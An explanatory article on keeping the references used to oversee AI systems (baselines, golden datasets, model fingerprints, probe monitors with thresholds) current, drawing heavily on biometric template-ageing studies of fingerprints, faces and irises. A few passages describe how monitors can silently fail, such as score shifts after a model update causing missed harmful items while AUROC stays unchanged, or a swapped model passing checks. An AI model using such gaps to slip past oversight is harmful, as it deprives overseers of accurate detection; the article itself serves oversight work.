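# How to keep the reference standards used to oversee AI systems up to date

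## What is a reference standard for an AI system, and how does one go out of date?

A reference standard for an AI system is a stored record that people compare with the system's current behaviour. It may contain a description of normal behaviour, a set of test questions with trusted answers, or a sample of the model's earlier output. Overseers use these records to judge whether a system still behaves as it did when they approved it. The records go out of date because companies update their models, users make new kinds of requests, and the tools that score the answers change. Researchers in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by face, fingerprint or iris, have studied a similar problem for decades. For example, a border gate may compare a traveller's face with a photograph taken nine years ago.

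Suppose a bank rents a language model to answer customers' questions. In January its engineers send the model 500 questions and save the answers. A second language model compares each answer with one the bank's staff wrote, and passes 455 (91 per cent). In June the engineers send the same questions to the same address, and 430 answers pass (86 per cent).

Several things could explain the gap. One is chance, since AI systems typically give varying outputs for identical input (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*). But a drop this large would be unusual by chance alone, because five points is about two and a half standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent samples. The provider may have replaced the model with a cheaper one. The company behind the grading model may have updated it in a way that made it stricter. Or the bank may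 have raised a fee in March, so that a correct answer in June is marked wrong because it doesn't match the answer staff wrote in the winter.

The bank should complain to the provider if the model got worse, and rewrite its own test if the test is at fault. It should not simply save June's answers as the new standard. If the model did get worse, 86 per cent becomes the baseline, and later comparisons will not show the loss.

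### Four kinds of reference

*Reference* is the general word for any such record. The names for particular kinds are not settled. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe the common terminology of AI monitoring as nascent. Four kinds matter here because each is used to answer a different question.

A *baseline* is a statistical description of how a system normally behaves. The bank might record that its assistant refuses 2 per cent of requests, writes 140 words on average and looks up an account in a third of conversations. If refusals rise to 9 per cent one day, somebody should find out why. A baseline doesn't show whether the normal behaviour is good, so an assistant that has given bad advice since its first day will still match its baseline.

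The bank needs a *golden dataset* to find out how good the answers are. This is a fixed set of test items with trusted answers or human scores, such as the bank's 500 questions. The nearest term in biometrics is "ground truth", which ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022) defines as annotations "that are taken to be correct". A note adds that people may refine the annotations as new information arrives. A golden dataset usually also needs a *judge*, which is a language model or a person that scores another system's outputs.

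A *fingerprint* is a record of a model's outputs on chosen inputs, used to tell whether the same model is still answering. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from a fixed set of prompts. Each prompt is sent several times, for a total of 800 very short requests, and every response is converted into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Each prompt therefore yields a cloud of points that can be compared with the cloud from a later fingerprint. The comparison does not measure quality. Two models could both score 91 per cent on the bank's questions and have quite different fingerprints, and a better model will fail to match the old fingerprint just as a worse one will.

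The remaining kind is a *monitor* with a stored threshold. A monitor flags unsafe content or behaviour while the system runs. Many monitors are *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. (In biometrics, "probe" means the fresh sample that a person presents.) The probe gives each item a score, and the operator chooses a *threshold*, say 0.8, above which the item goes to a human reviewer. The reference, which is easy to overlook, consists of the labelled examples the engineers used to choose 0.8 and the error rates they measured at the time. Operators use it to judge whether a particular item is harmful.

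### How a machine recognises a person from an old record

Biometric recognition starts with *enrolment*, which creates a person's first record. A camera or scanner captures an image of the face, finger or eye. Software checks the image's quality and keeps only the measurements that are distinctive and repeatable. The system stores these as a *template*. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, "template" means only stored measurements, while "biometric reference" is the wider class that also includes plain images, such as a passport photograph. In looser use, "template" covers both.

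Months or years later, the person presents the same finger again. The software extracts measurements from the new sample and compares them with the template to produce a *match score*, which measures how similar the two are. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system accepts the person. Some systems, including many used for iris recognition, report a distance instead, so a lower number means a better match.

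The system may reject someone who is who they claim to be, or it may accept a stranger. The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons between people and their own templates that end in rejection. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that end in acceptance. In an invented example, an office measures both rates at its entrance gate with 10,000 comparisons of staff with their own templates and 10,000 comparisons between different people, and repeats the test eight years later.

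| When | Threshold | Own template, wrongly rejected | Different person, wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after enrolment | 0.60 | 200 (2%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Soon after enrolment | 0.70 | 500 (5%) | 1 (0.01%) |
| Eight years later | 0.60 | 600 (6%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Eight years later | 0.50 | 200 (2%) | 80 (0.8%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 keeps out nine of the ten strangers but more than doubles the number of staff wrongly refused entry. No threshold removes both errors unless the scores for staff and strangers don't overlap. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021) calls this relationship the "detection error trade-off". The *operating point* is the threshold score an operator chooses, together with the resulting error rates. These rates are per comparison, so a gate that allows three attempts will turn away fewer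 of its own staff than the table suggests.

After eight years, the false non-match rate at 0.60 has tripled, although nobody has changed the gate. This is *template ageing*, the rise in recognition errors as time since enrolment grows. The same testing standard (ISO/IEC, 2021) attributes it to changes over time in the biometric characteristic and in its presentation, which is how a person holds the finger or faces the camera. The standard therefore requires testers to leave a gap between enrolment and the later samples that resembles the gap in real use, or as long a gap as they can manage if they don't know it. A test that enrols people and takes the later samples on the same afternoon can measure only the top row of the table, not the third.

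The terminology is still changing. ISO/IEC's 2022 vocabulary deprecates "template ageing" in favour of "reference ageing" because stored images age too. ISO/IEC registered a draft revision of the testing standard in April 2026. Specialists disagree about whether a temporary change, such as a wider pupil in a dim room, should count as ageing.

The office can lower the threshold to 0.50, which brings rejections of staff back to 2 per cent but lets in eight times as many strangers. Or it can replace each old template with one from a fresh sample, which is called *re-enrolment*. That should bring results back to roughly those in the top row, but it requires everyone to come in.

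How soon either step becomes necessary depends on how fast scores fall, which differs between faces, fingers and irises. Grother (2014), in *Biometric Ageing*, gives the simplest model of this decline as accuracy = *a* − *b*Δ*T*, where Δ*T* is the time between enrolment and recognition, *a* is the initial accuracy and *b* is the rate of loss. If this formula holds, an agency can issue new documents before typical scores fall to the threshold. He then lists what the formula leaves out: the decline may follow a curve, it may depend on a person's age at enrolment, and its rate may vary from person to person. The formula fits a rented AI model even less well, because the model can stay identical for five months and then be replaced overnight.

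### Carrying the two errors over to AI

The biometric terms apply almost directly to model fingerprints. Taking a model's first fingerprint is its enrolment, and the fingerprint is the template. The distance between January's clouds of points and June's serves as the match score. A false non-match is an alarm about a model that has not changed in any way that matters. A false match is a missed replacement, where the provider has put a cheaper model behind the same address and the check still passes.

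Small error rates add up when checks are frequent. A fingerprint check that runs every four hours with a false non-match rate of 1 per cent will raise about 22 false alarms a year. An engineer who has investigated a dozen of them may not examine the next one carefully.

The phrase "in any way that matters" requires a decision about which changes count. Biometric testers don't have to make this decision, because they can establish from outside the system whether two samples come from the same finger. ISO/IEC's vocabulary uses "mated" for a pair of samples that share a source, and specifies that this rests on non-biometric information. Nothing comparable settles whether two deployments are "the same model". Leshin and colleagues list things that can change while an endpoint (the address to which customers send their requests) still looks healthy, including the weights (the numbers a model learned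 in training), quantization (storing those numbers less precisely to save money), the software that runs the model, and the hardware underneath. A bank that cares only about the answers it gets may call the same weights on new chips the same model, while an auditor who approved one particular installation may not. Neither error rate has a meaning until the overseer has written down which changes count.

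Only fingerprints are used for matching in this strict sense. A golden dataset is a measuring scale that gives a score, such as 91 or 86. As with a thermometer, one should check whether the marks are still in the right place and whether there is room left at the top. If every new model scores 99 per cent, the test can no longer separate better models from worse ones. False alarms and misses arise only when somebody sets a pass mark, such as 90 per cent, and acts on it.

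Monitors are classifiers that sort items into harmful and harmless, so their two possible errors are missing a harmful item and sending a harmless one to a reviewer. The trade-off in the table applies to them unchanged, because ISO/IEC defines it for any system that uses a threshold to sort things into two groups.

*AUROC* ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), a common measure of monitors, can fail to reveal ageing. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. For example, a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 makes no errors on two harmful items scored 0.90 and 0.85 and two harmless ones scored 0.60 and 0.50. If an update to the model lowers every score by 0.2, the monitor catches neither harmful item, but AUROC stays at its maximum of 1 because both still score above the harmless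 ones.

Baselines fit the biometric scheme least well because they describe a range, so there is no second identity to mistake for the first. A baseline gives a false alarm when behavior is unusual but nothing is wrong, and it misses harm that stays within the usual range or that developed slowly enough to become part of it.

A reference is *stale* when it no longer gives the error rates its makers set it up to give, whatever its age. A fingerprint taken in January is still good in June if the deployment has not changed. It is also still good if the provider has swapped the model, because it should then fail to match. But suppose the provider moves the same model to new hardware, the outputs shift slightly, and the overseer has decided not to count hardware changes. Every check will then raise a false alarm, so the fingerprint is stale even if it was taken last week.

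*Refreshing* a reference means re-measuring, recalibrating or replacing it. At the office gate, these would mean running the 10,000 comparisons again, moving the threshold, or re-enrolling the staff. A biometric operator loses no evidence it wanted to keep by doing any of these. A border agency tries to recognise the same traveller despite changes in their face, and a new photograph makes that easier. An AI overseer often keeps the old record to detect change, so replacing it at the wrong time destroys the evidence. This is the main reason biometric practices only partly apply to AI oversight.

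### Three sources of drift

*Drift* is change over time, gradual or sudden, and it can enter a comparison from three places.

The monitored system may change. For example, a provider might install a new version of a model at the same address, and a bank's assistant that uses the model might start answering in bullet points that the bank's software can't read. Uptime and speed would look the same as the day before.

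The inputs may change while the model stays the same. In April the bank opens accounts for teenagers, who ask about pocket money and lost cards in short, misspelt messages. The assistant starts giving shorter answers and looking up accounts less often. Measured against January's baseline, it seems to be a different system, but the shift comes from the change in customers.

The instrument may change. The judge that scores the bank's 500 answers is itself a rented model, and after an update it begins to fail answers that omit a greeting. Measurement specialists call this *instrumental drift*. JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology defines it as a change over time in what an instrument indicates, caused by the instrument's own properties. The definition excludes changes in the quantity being measured and any recognised outside influence.

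The definition of ageing in biometrics once made the same three-way distinction. Tabassi, Quinn and Chumakov, in *IREX VI Temporal Stability of Iris Recognition Accuracy*, quote an earlier wording of the ISO/IEC testing standard that attributed rising errors to changes in "the biometric pattern, its presentation, and the sensor", which correspond roughly to the system, its inputs and the instrument. The 2021 definition no longer includes the sensor.

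The three are not always easy to separate. According to ISO/IEC's testing standard, one often cannot separate a change in the characteristic from a change in its presentation, as with facial expression. A similar problem arises in AI with the "system prompt", the standing instructions that many deployments put in front of every conversation. Leshin and colleagues count a change in those instructions as a change in the endpoint, but the model receives them only as more input. The bank's raised fee is also hard to classify, because the fee changed in March while the answer key stayed the same. It is still most useful to treat this as a fault in the instrument, since the error is in the measurement and the model may be working correctly.

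The four kinds of reference differ in which of these changes can affect them. A fingerprint uses fixed prompts, so new customers cannot affect it. A golden dataset also fixes the inputs, but the model and the judge can still change. A baseline drawn from live traffic is exposed to all of these changes at once, so it reacts quickly but is hard to interpret. A probe takes its readings inside the model, so an update to the model can alter what those readings mean even if the probe itself is unchanged.

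You can separate the sources by holding some fixed while the others vary. To isolate changes in the judge, use of an *anchor set* is one method: the judge re-scores a fixed set of items with frozen human scores at regular intervals. Because neither the items nor the human scores can change, any lasting change beyond the judge's ordinary run-to-run variation comes from the judge.

The bank already has what it needs for a cruder version, because its engineers saved January's answers. They can have June's judge grade those answers. If only about 430 pass, the judge has become stricter and the model may not have changed. If about 455 still pass, the model's answers have changed, and someone has to read the new failures to find out how many quote the new fee correctly.

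## How fast does biometric matching decay after enrolment?

In the invented office-gate example, wrongful rejections tripled in eight years. To measure the real rate, researchers need records of the same people over a long time, and police forces have some of the largest collections. Officers fingerprint and photograph everyone they book, so a person who is arrested repeatedly may have records spanning more than a decade. In these records, adults' fingerprints become slightly less similar to their earlier prints over 12 years, but almost never enough to cause a rejection. Adults' faces steadily become less similar to their earlier photographs, though a good matching program still recognises nearly everyone for five to ten years. Teenagers' faces change much faster.

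### Why researchers fit a line to each person

Arrest records are uneven. One person may have five photographs over six years, and another may have sixty. It is tempting to put all the comparisons on one graph and draw a single line through them, but this can get even the direction of change wrong. Here is an invented case with three people:

| Person | Years since enrolment | Match scores |
|---|---|---|
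| Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 60, 59, 58 |
| Ben | 5, 6, 7 | 70, 69, 68 |
| Cleo | 9, 10, 11 | 80, 79, 78 |

Each person's match score here falls by one point a year. But a single line fitted to all nine scores rises by about 2.3 points a year, because the people with the longest gaps since enrolment happen to have the clearest prints. An agency that relied on that line would conclude that old templates work better than new ones.

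Yoon and Jain (2014) illustrate the reverse case in *On the Persistence of Fingerprints*, in which pooled scores seem to fall although each person's scores are rising. Grother (2026) similarly warns in *Face Recognition* that simple regression on iris data ignores which eye each score came from.

The studies below avoid this with a two-level model, also called a multilevel or mixed-effects model. It keeps the straight line of Grother's earlier formula, *a* − *b*Δ*T*, but gives each person a line of their own:

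score = (*a* + *aᵢ*) − (*b* + *bᵢ*)Δ*T* + noise

Here *a* is the average starting score and *b* is the average loss per year. The terms *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are person *i*'s departures from those averages, so someone with a positive *bᵢ* loses points faster than average. The noise covers whatever differs from one visit to the next, such as lighting or a dirty scanner. The first level of the model describes change within a person, and the second describes how people differ. Fitting the model gives estimates of *a*, *b* and how widely the personal terms vary. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, it would correctly estimate starting scores of 61, 75 and 89, and a loss of one point a year for each.

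Matching programs use different scales, so researchers usually convert scores to standard deviations. One standard deviation is a typical distance between a program's same-person scores and their average.

### Fingers

The ridge pattern on an adult fingertip is very durable. For his book *Finger Prints* (1892), Francis Galton compared 11 pairs of prints from six people and found only one of 389 minutiae (points where a ridge ends or splits) missing. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* summarises more recent work by Monson and colleagues, who found small changes in how minutiae looked, but no minutiae appeared or disappeared. Finer details, such as pores and the shape of ridge edges, did not persist.

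Matching software compares images of a finger, so a match can fail even if the finger itself hasn't changed. To measure the matching itself, Yoon and Jain obtained the prints of 15,597 people whom the Michigan State Police had booked at least five times over a span of five to 12 years. In the 2014 analysis, two commercial programs compared every pair of prints from each person's right index finger.

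The scores fell as the time between prints grew, and the fall was too consistent to be chance. Yoon and Jain then fitted a second two-level model to the program's decisions to accept or reject each pair. They set the threshold so that the false match rate was 0.01 per cent, or one stranger in 10,000. The probability of a correct acceptance stayed close to 1 for the full 12 years, because same-finger scores start so far above the threshold that a slow decline still leaves them above it.

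*Longitudinal Study of Fingerprint Recognition* (Yoon and Jain, 2015) also found that accuracy is stable when all ten fingers are combined. This is much less certain if either print in a pair has poor image quality.

Quality mattered more than time in the 2014 analysis too. Yoon and Jain fitted separate models of the match scores using time, the person's age, and the quality of the worse print in the pair. The quality model fitted best of the three, though a model combining all three factors did better still. Gender and race added almost nothing. An agency with a limited budget for re-enrolment might therefore do better to call in people with low-quality prints before people with old ones.

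*The Impact of Template Aging* (Praprotnik, 2016) describes two less reassuring studies from 2005. Schuckers and Lopez examined the index fingers of 6,000 people over three years and found no change in scores for the left finger and a slight decline for the right. Arnold, Busch and Ihmor used a long-term database from the German federal police and found that false rejections doubled over ten years.

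The German and Michigan results can both be correct, even though they seem to conflict. A false non-match rate that rises from 0.5 to 1 per cent has doubled, but the probability of acceptance is still 99 per cent. Whether the increase matters depends on traffic. It would turn away an extra 500 people a day at a border with 100,000 daily crossings, but would have little effect in an office with 200 staff. The two groups also used different software, ten years apart.

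### Faces

The best evidence on adult faces comes from mugshots. *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging* (Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain, 2017) used two sets. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida supplied 147,784 photographs of 18,007 people, taken between 1994 and 2010. The Michigan State Police supplied 82,450 photographs of 9,572 people, taken between 2002 and 2015. Everyone was at least 18 in their first photograph, which served as the enrolment. Commercial matching programs compared each later photograph with the first.

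The work repeats a study by Best-Rowden and Jain, who ran an older version of one of the programs on the same Florida photographs. The table gives the average yearly drop in score, in standard deviations, and the number of years before the scores of the weakest 1 per cent of people begin to fall below the threshold. The two right-hand columns are for thresholds with different false match rates.

| Program and photographs | Loss per year | Years at 0.01% false matches | Years at 0.1% false matches |
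|---|---|---|---|
| A, older version, Florida | 0.136 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| A, newer version, Florida | 0.143 | 10.5 | 13.0 |
| A, newer version, Michigan | 0.108 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| B, Michigan | 0.104 | 5.5 | 9.5 |

The average loss of similarity is a poor guide to how long a template lasts. On the Michigan photographs, programs A and B lose similarity at almost the same rate, but A's templates last four years longer at the stricter threshold. The threshold matters about as much as the program. An agency that accepts ten times as many false matches gets two to four more years from a template.

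Program B does somewhat better in the paper's headline figures than in this table. Deb and colleagues report that, with photographs of average quality, the programs can verify 99 per cent of people for up to 10.5 and 8.5 years. Program B is more sensitive to bad photographs, so its figure drops from 8.5 years to 5.5 when the model doesn't account for photograph quality. The lower figure is better for planning if an agency can't control how its photographs are taken.

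The "99 per cent of people" estimate is about each person's fitted line. Individual photographs scatter around that line, so someone whose line is only just above the threshold will fail to match almost half the time. For the newer version of A on the Florida photographs, the scatter has a standard deviation of about 0.54, equal to nearly four years of average ageing.

The rate of decline also differed between groups, and the differences depended on the program. With program A, women's scores started lower than men's and fell at about the same rate, while White people's scores fell faster than Black people's. With program B, men and women had almost identical results, while Black people had higher scores and a slower decline than White people. Deb and colleagues think the likely cause is the mix of people in the photographs used to train each program. If they are right, part of the apparent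 effect of ageing comes from the software.

### When does a falling score become a rejection?

The arithmetic is simple if a score falls in a straight line. Call the distance between the starting score and the threshold the *headroom*. Then:

years until rejection = headroom ÷ loss per year

Suppose a person's score starts 2 standard deviations above the threshold and falls by 0.125 standard deviations a year. It crosses the threshold after 2 ÷ 0.125 = 16 years. The score of a person who ages twice as fast falls by 0.25 a year and crosses after 8 years. If that person also had a poor enrolment photograph, and so started only 1 standard deviation above the threshold, the score would cross after 4 years.

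An agency that knows only the average would plan for 16 years, but the people who age fastest would start having trouble at the gate in half that time or less. The two-level model estimates how widely the personal slopes vary, so an agency can use it to estimate how many such people there are. For the newer version of A on the Florida photographs, the yearly losses have a mean of 0.143 and a standard deviation of 0.06. If the losses follow a bell curve, fewer than one person in 100 loses similarity at least twice as fast as the average. On the Michigan photographs, the mean is 0.108 and the standard deviation is 0.09, so the same assumption gives about one person in nine.

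The Michigan figure is less alarming than it looks because people whose scores started high also tended to see them fall faster (the correlation is about 0.6), so many of those with the fastest declines had a wide margin to begin with. In the Florida data, starting score and rate of decline were almost unrelated.

On the same estimates, an agency planning from the average would allow more than twice as long as its weakest 1 per cent of templates last. For the Florida photographs, the average line falls from 0.72 to −0.78 on the standardised scale over 10.5 years. The lines also spread apart. Their variance is 0.25 at enrolment, and the differences in slope add 0.0036 × Δ*T*², or 0.40 after 10.5 years. With a small correction, their standard deviation grows from 0.50 to 0.78. The band that holds 99 per cent of the lines then reaches down to about −2.8, which is roughly the stricter threshold.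 The average line would take about 24 years to fall that far.

These calculations all assume that each person's scores follow a straight line over time, and 24 years is well beyond the 16 that the Florida records cover. The bell curve is also an approximation, and the scatter of scores around people's lines departed from it. To check how certain the average slopes were, Deb and colleagues refitted the model 1,000 times on random resamples of people, keeping each person's scores together. The estimates for the extreme 1 per cent depend more on the bell curve than the averages do.

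Headroom is also a useful idea for AI references that have a pass mark. The bank's assistant scored 91 per cent in January, so a pass mark of 90 leaves one point of headroom and a pass mark of 80 leaves eleven. With a rented model, the bank can use headroom to work out how large a drop it can tolerate, but not when to expect one. The bank should also check the score for each topic, since answers about mortgages could get much worse while the overall score barely changes.

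### How much have better algorithms helped?

Newer matching programs have helped a great deal, although it is less clear that they have slowed the decline itself. The two versions of program A give the cleanest comparison because they were tested on the same photographs. The newer version lasted 10.5 years instead of 6.5, but its scores fell by 0.143 standard deviations a year, compared with 0.136 for the old one. Its margin above the match threshold was larger because it gave higher scores to photographs of the same person and its threshold for a 0.01 per cent false match rate was lower, at 0.49 instead of 0.53.

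The slightly steeper slope may not mean much, because each version's loss is measured in units of its own spread of scores, and those units differ. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the upgrade slowed the decline in match scores as faces age. It raised the starting scores, so they can fall further before a match fails.

NIST's evaluations cover many more programs. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, enrolled the earliest photographs of 3.1 million adults and searched for them using 10.3 million photographs taken up to 18 years later. This is harder than checking one person against one template, because the program must pick the right person out of the whole database. Ageing can lower that person's score until it falls below the threshold or below a stranger's score.

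Miss rates rose steadily with time for every program, but the differences between programs were larger than the effect of time. The more accurate programs made fewer errors after 18 years than moderately accurate ones made after four. Time also had a considerably larger effect than database size, even when the number of enrolled people grew from 640,000 to 12 million.

Grother and colleagues found that accurate programs tend to be less sensitive to ageing. They measured sensitivity by the number of errors and did not estimate a yearly rate of loss. Errors would fall if match scores started further above the threshold or if they declined more slowly, so the result doesn't show which of the two improved.

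In June 2026, Grother reported running four programs on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two programs from 2014 failed to match them, and one of these gave the pair a score that 48 per cent of comparisons between strangers would also reach. Two programs from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match, with a score that fewer than one in two million comparisons between strangers would reach. Grother also placed his own 2004 portrait in a database with 12 million other people. When he searched with a photograph of himself from 2021, the portrait was the top candidate, with a high score.

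Each of these demonstrations used one face, and both men were adults in the older photograph. Grother still lists long-term ageing as a source of error, along with very poor images, injuries and children. One of his conditions for a leading program to succeed every time is that the stored photograph is "not more than X years old", but he gives no value for X.

An agency that stored photographs can run better software over them and extend their useful life by years without calling anyone back in. If it stored only templates, changing supplier means enrolling everyone again because, as Grother and colleagues explain, each company's templates are in a private format that other companies' software can't read. Exchange between systems therefore depends on the images.

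### Children and teenagers

The mugshot studies leave out anyone under 18, and Grother's 2026 results show why those studies' yearly losses should not be applied to children. NIST built a database of 1.6 million photographs of people arriving by air and searched it 3.8 million times with photographs taken 10 to 15 years later. It balanced the searches by sex, age group and time between photographs, so a shortage of teenagers can't explain the results.

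A 2024 face search program from Clearview AI missed 15.5 per cent of girls and 22.3 per cent of boys when it searched for them ten years after they had enrolled as young teenagers. Recognition worked best for people between 30 and 60. Men were generally easier to recognise than women, except in the teenage years. Some other programs did much better on the same task.

The timing of the loss matters as well as its size. In results for a 2023 Panasonic program, misses rose only slowly between the tenth and fifteenth years, but they were higher for people enrolled as teenagers. That suggests most of the teenagers' loss came earlier, while their faces were still growing. If so, a straight line fitted over 15 years would understate the loss in the first few years and overstate it later. An agency that photographs a 13-year-old needs to know how much accuracy is lost in those first few years, which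 a 15-year average doesn't show.

Children's fingers change more predictably, so software can adjust for their growth and keep using an old record. Between infancy and adulthood a fingertip grows much more in length than in width, so enlarging an old print evenly won't make it fit the adult finger. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a growth model by Markert and colleagues that can help compensate for this uneven growth when police search for a print in a database.

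## How can real ageing be told apart from changes in measurement?

A match score can fall because the body has changed or because the measurement has. The iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, is a well-documented case because two research groups studied it and reached opposite conclusions. A 1994 patent called iris texture "immutable over a person's life". Kevin Bowyer, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, said in the university's *New Notre Dame research raises questions about iris recognition systems* that nobody had looked for ageing because everyone believed there was none.

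In 2012 his group reported that iris recognition became much less reliable within three years. A year later, NIST examined millions of border crossings and found almost no ageing. The two sides disagreed about the effect of pupil size, about failed attempts missing from the border records, and about what "ageing" should cover.

### The Notre Dame result

*Template Aging in Iris Biometrics* (Baker and Bowyer) found that false rejections rose by about 50 per cent or more when the two pictures of an eye were taken years apart, but it studied only 23 people. *Analysis of Template Aging in Iris Biometrics* (Fenker and Bowyer, 2012) compared pictures taken about a month apart with those taken one, two and three years apart. At a strict threshold, with a false match rate of one in two million, the false non-match rate was 153 per cent higher after three years than after a month (95 per cent confidence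 interval 85 to 307 per cent).

Tabassi and colleagues report that the 153 per cent increase was a rise in the false non-match rate from 9.6 to 24.3 per cent, in a group of 32 people. Press coverage often quoted the increase without the two rates, under headlines such as "Ageing eyes hinder biometric scans". Government agencies that had bought iris systems, or were considering it, wanted to know whether they would have to re-enrol everyone, and several asked NIST to resolve the contradiction.

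### Nine years of border crossings

NIST responded with the 2013 report *IREX VI*, by Tabassi and colleagues. It used the logs of NEXUS, a Canadian programme in which frequent travellers pay to enrol and cross the border at self-service kiosks. The logs held 5.7 million successful recognitions of about 350,000 people, but no pictures.

Iris software turns each picture into a long string of ones and zeros. It compares two strings by their *Hamming distance*, which is roughly the share of digits that differ. NEXUS accepted a traveller if the distance was below about 0.27.

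Tabassi and colleagues fitted the two-level model described earlier, with a separate line for each eye and extra terms for pupil size. Their best estimate comes from 7,876 eyes (the report's summary counts them as people), each with at least 40 recognitions spread over four to nine years. The average distance rose by about 0.003 a decade (8 in 10 million a day). By comparison, an average person's distance varies by about 0.04 from one visit to the next, and enrolling on a different model of camera added 0.05.

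By the headroom formula, this matters little. An average traveller enrolled on the newer camera scores about 0.15, which leaves 0.12 before rejection. At 0.003 a decade, the average would take about 400 years to reach the threshold. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, it would take about 40 years.

The exact figure deserves less confidence because the distance rose three to four times as fast for people who had enrolled on an older camera, although everyone used the newer camera at the border. Tabassi and colleagues could not explain this. The camera that took someone's first picture can't affect how fast their iris ages, so part of the trend probably comes from the measurement or from differences between the two groups of travellers. Even the faster rate adds only about 0.01 to the distance in a decade.

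A low average could also hide a few people who age quickly. Tabassi and colleagues therefore tested whether each eye scored worse in the second half of its record than in the first. The test flagged about 1.1 per cent of eyes enrolled on the newer camera, when it would flag about 1 per cent by chance alone. Some eyes did get worse much faster than average, but many of them still matched well at the end of the period.

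### Smaller pupils in 2010

This left the Notre Dame errors unexplained. Tabassi and colleagues ran eight newer commercial programs on the Notre Dame pictures from 2008 to 2010, and most showed the same rise in errors. But pictures from 2008 and 2009 matched each other almost as well as pictures from the same term, while pictures from 2009 and 2010 matched about as badly as pictures from 2008 and 2010. If irises were ageing steadily, errors should have risen by similar amounts over both one-year gaps, so something had changed between the 2009 and 2010 sessions.

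Most people's pupils were smaller in 2010. When a pupil widens, it squeezes the iris into a narrower ring, and software corrects for this only imperfectly, so two pictures of one eye match less well if the pupil is wide in one and narrow in the other. Tabassi and colleagues estimated how strongly each eye's scores depended on the difference in pupil size, and subtracted that effect from the score of every comparison. This correction did not use the time between pictures, yet it removed most of the apparent ageing.

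The Notre Dame researchers had also considered pupil size. In the later pictures, they dropped pairs whose pupil sizes differed by more than a set limit, but the limit was so loose that it removed only 65 of the 2,097 pictures in the two-year comparison. In the earlier study, they averaged pupil differences over many pairs, which hides the mismatched pairs that cause the problem.

NIST's explanation has gaps. The adjustment worked less well on the older pictures, from 2004 to 2008. NIST could not analyse the 2011 pictures for legal reasons, so it never tested its explanation on the three-year comparison that produced the 153 per cent figure. It did examine the two-year rise, which was 82 per cent.

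### Which objections have force?

Bowyer and his doctoral student Estefan Ortiz published several critiques, including *Critical examination of the IREX VI results* (2015). In a conference talk, *Comments on Iris Template Aging and IREX VI*, Bowyer called for NIST to withdraw and redo the IREX VI report. Grother, Matey and Quinn replied for NIST in November 2015, in an article with the same short title as the report, *IREX VI*.

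The most serious objection is that the border system recorded a distance only when it accepted the traveller, which can hide ageing. In an invented example, a traveller crosses four times in 2008 with distances of 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26, an average of 0.23. By 2012 every distance has risen by 0.04, to 0.24, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.30. The last two are over the threshold, so they are not logged. The logged average is therefore 0.25, a rise of only half the actual amount, and the log contains no rejections in either year.

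Grother and colleagues accepted that this lowers the estimate and used their critics' figures to judge by how much. When Bowyer and Ortiz cut off the Notre Dame scores at 0.27, the estimated rate of ageing fell by about 15 per cent. Correcting for a reduction of that size would raise NIST's figure from about 0.0028 to 0.0033 a decade, which is within the figure's stated uncertainty. The 15 per cent is only a guide, because the reduction depends on how close people's scores are to the threshold. It would be larger for travellers enrolled on the older camera, whose distances average about 0.19.

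Grother and colleagues also argued that someone whose iris was gradually becoming unrecognisable would show a worsening trend before their last successful crossing. This is a good answer for slow ageing, but it doesn't cover someone whose iris changes suddenly and who returns to the staffed desk after a few rejections.

A related objection is that travellers could have up to three pairs of pictures taken at each crossing, and the log kept only the successful pair. In 2013, NIST did not know which attempt had succeeded. Ortiz (2015), working with Bowyer, obtained fuller logs covering 8.9 million crossings and found that matches were clearly worse on the second attempt than on the first. This suggests that some travellers have a lasting problem, because if first attempts failed only through bad luck, such as a blink, second attempts should match as well as other travellers' first attempts.

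Grother and colleagues replied that a poor first picture is irrelevant if the iris matches seconds later. That is reasonable if the question is whether the iris has changed. But the agency running the kiosks could treat a rise in the number of attempts as an early sign of stale templates, and these logs could not show such a rise. Neither side estimated how much the retries changed the measured ageing rate.

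Ortiz also objected that NIST had mixed left and right eyes. For most of the period the kiosk tried the right eye only when the left had failed, so right-eye scores were worse, and the rule changed twice. This matters little to the result, because Tabassi and colleagues had repeated the analysis with left eyes alone and the rate rose by no more than 0.5 in 10 million a day. Ortiz's objection about location is stronger, because the 69 kiosks had different lighting, travellers' use of them shifted over the years, and NIST's model did not account for which kiosk was used.

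Bowyer objected that pupils shrink with age, so a model that includes their size may attribute some of the effect of time to pupil size. In his example from a simple regression, adding the difference in pupil size cut the estimated ageing rate from 3.5 to 1.4 per 100,000 a day. The lower rate is still about 18 times NIST's estimate, which makes it the strongest figure supporting Notre Dame's position. But the Notre Dame pupils had changed abruptly between sessions, and a straight-line correction may not remove all of that change's effect.

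Grother and colleagues tested the objection on the border data by leaving pupil size out of the model. The ageing estimate fell to roughly zero, but it should have risen if the objection were right. They also measured directly how pupils shrink over a lifetime, and found that about three decades of shrinkage would equal one standard deviation of the ordinary variation in a person's pupil size.

The weakest objection was that false matches had contaminated the data with strangers' scores. NIST calculated that false matches made up less than 0.001 per cent of the log.

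Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to define ageing. Notre Dame followed the older ISO/IEC wording, which also counts changes in presentation and the sensor as ageing. NIST counted only irreversible changes to the healthy iris or the surrounding anatomy that make matches steadily worse. The University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame researchers point to errors in NIST report on iris aging* acknowledged that both sets of findings could be correct, since the two groups measured different things.

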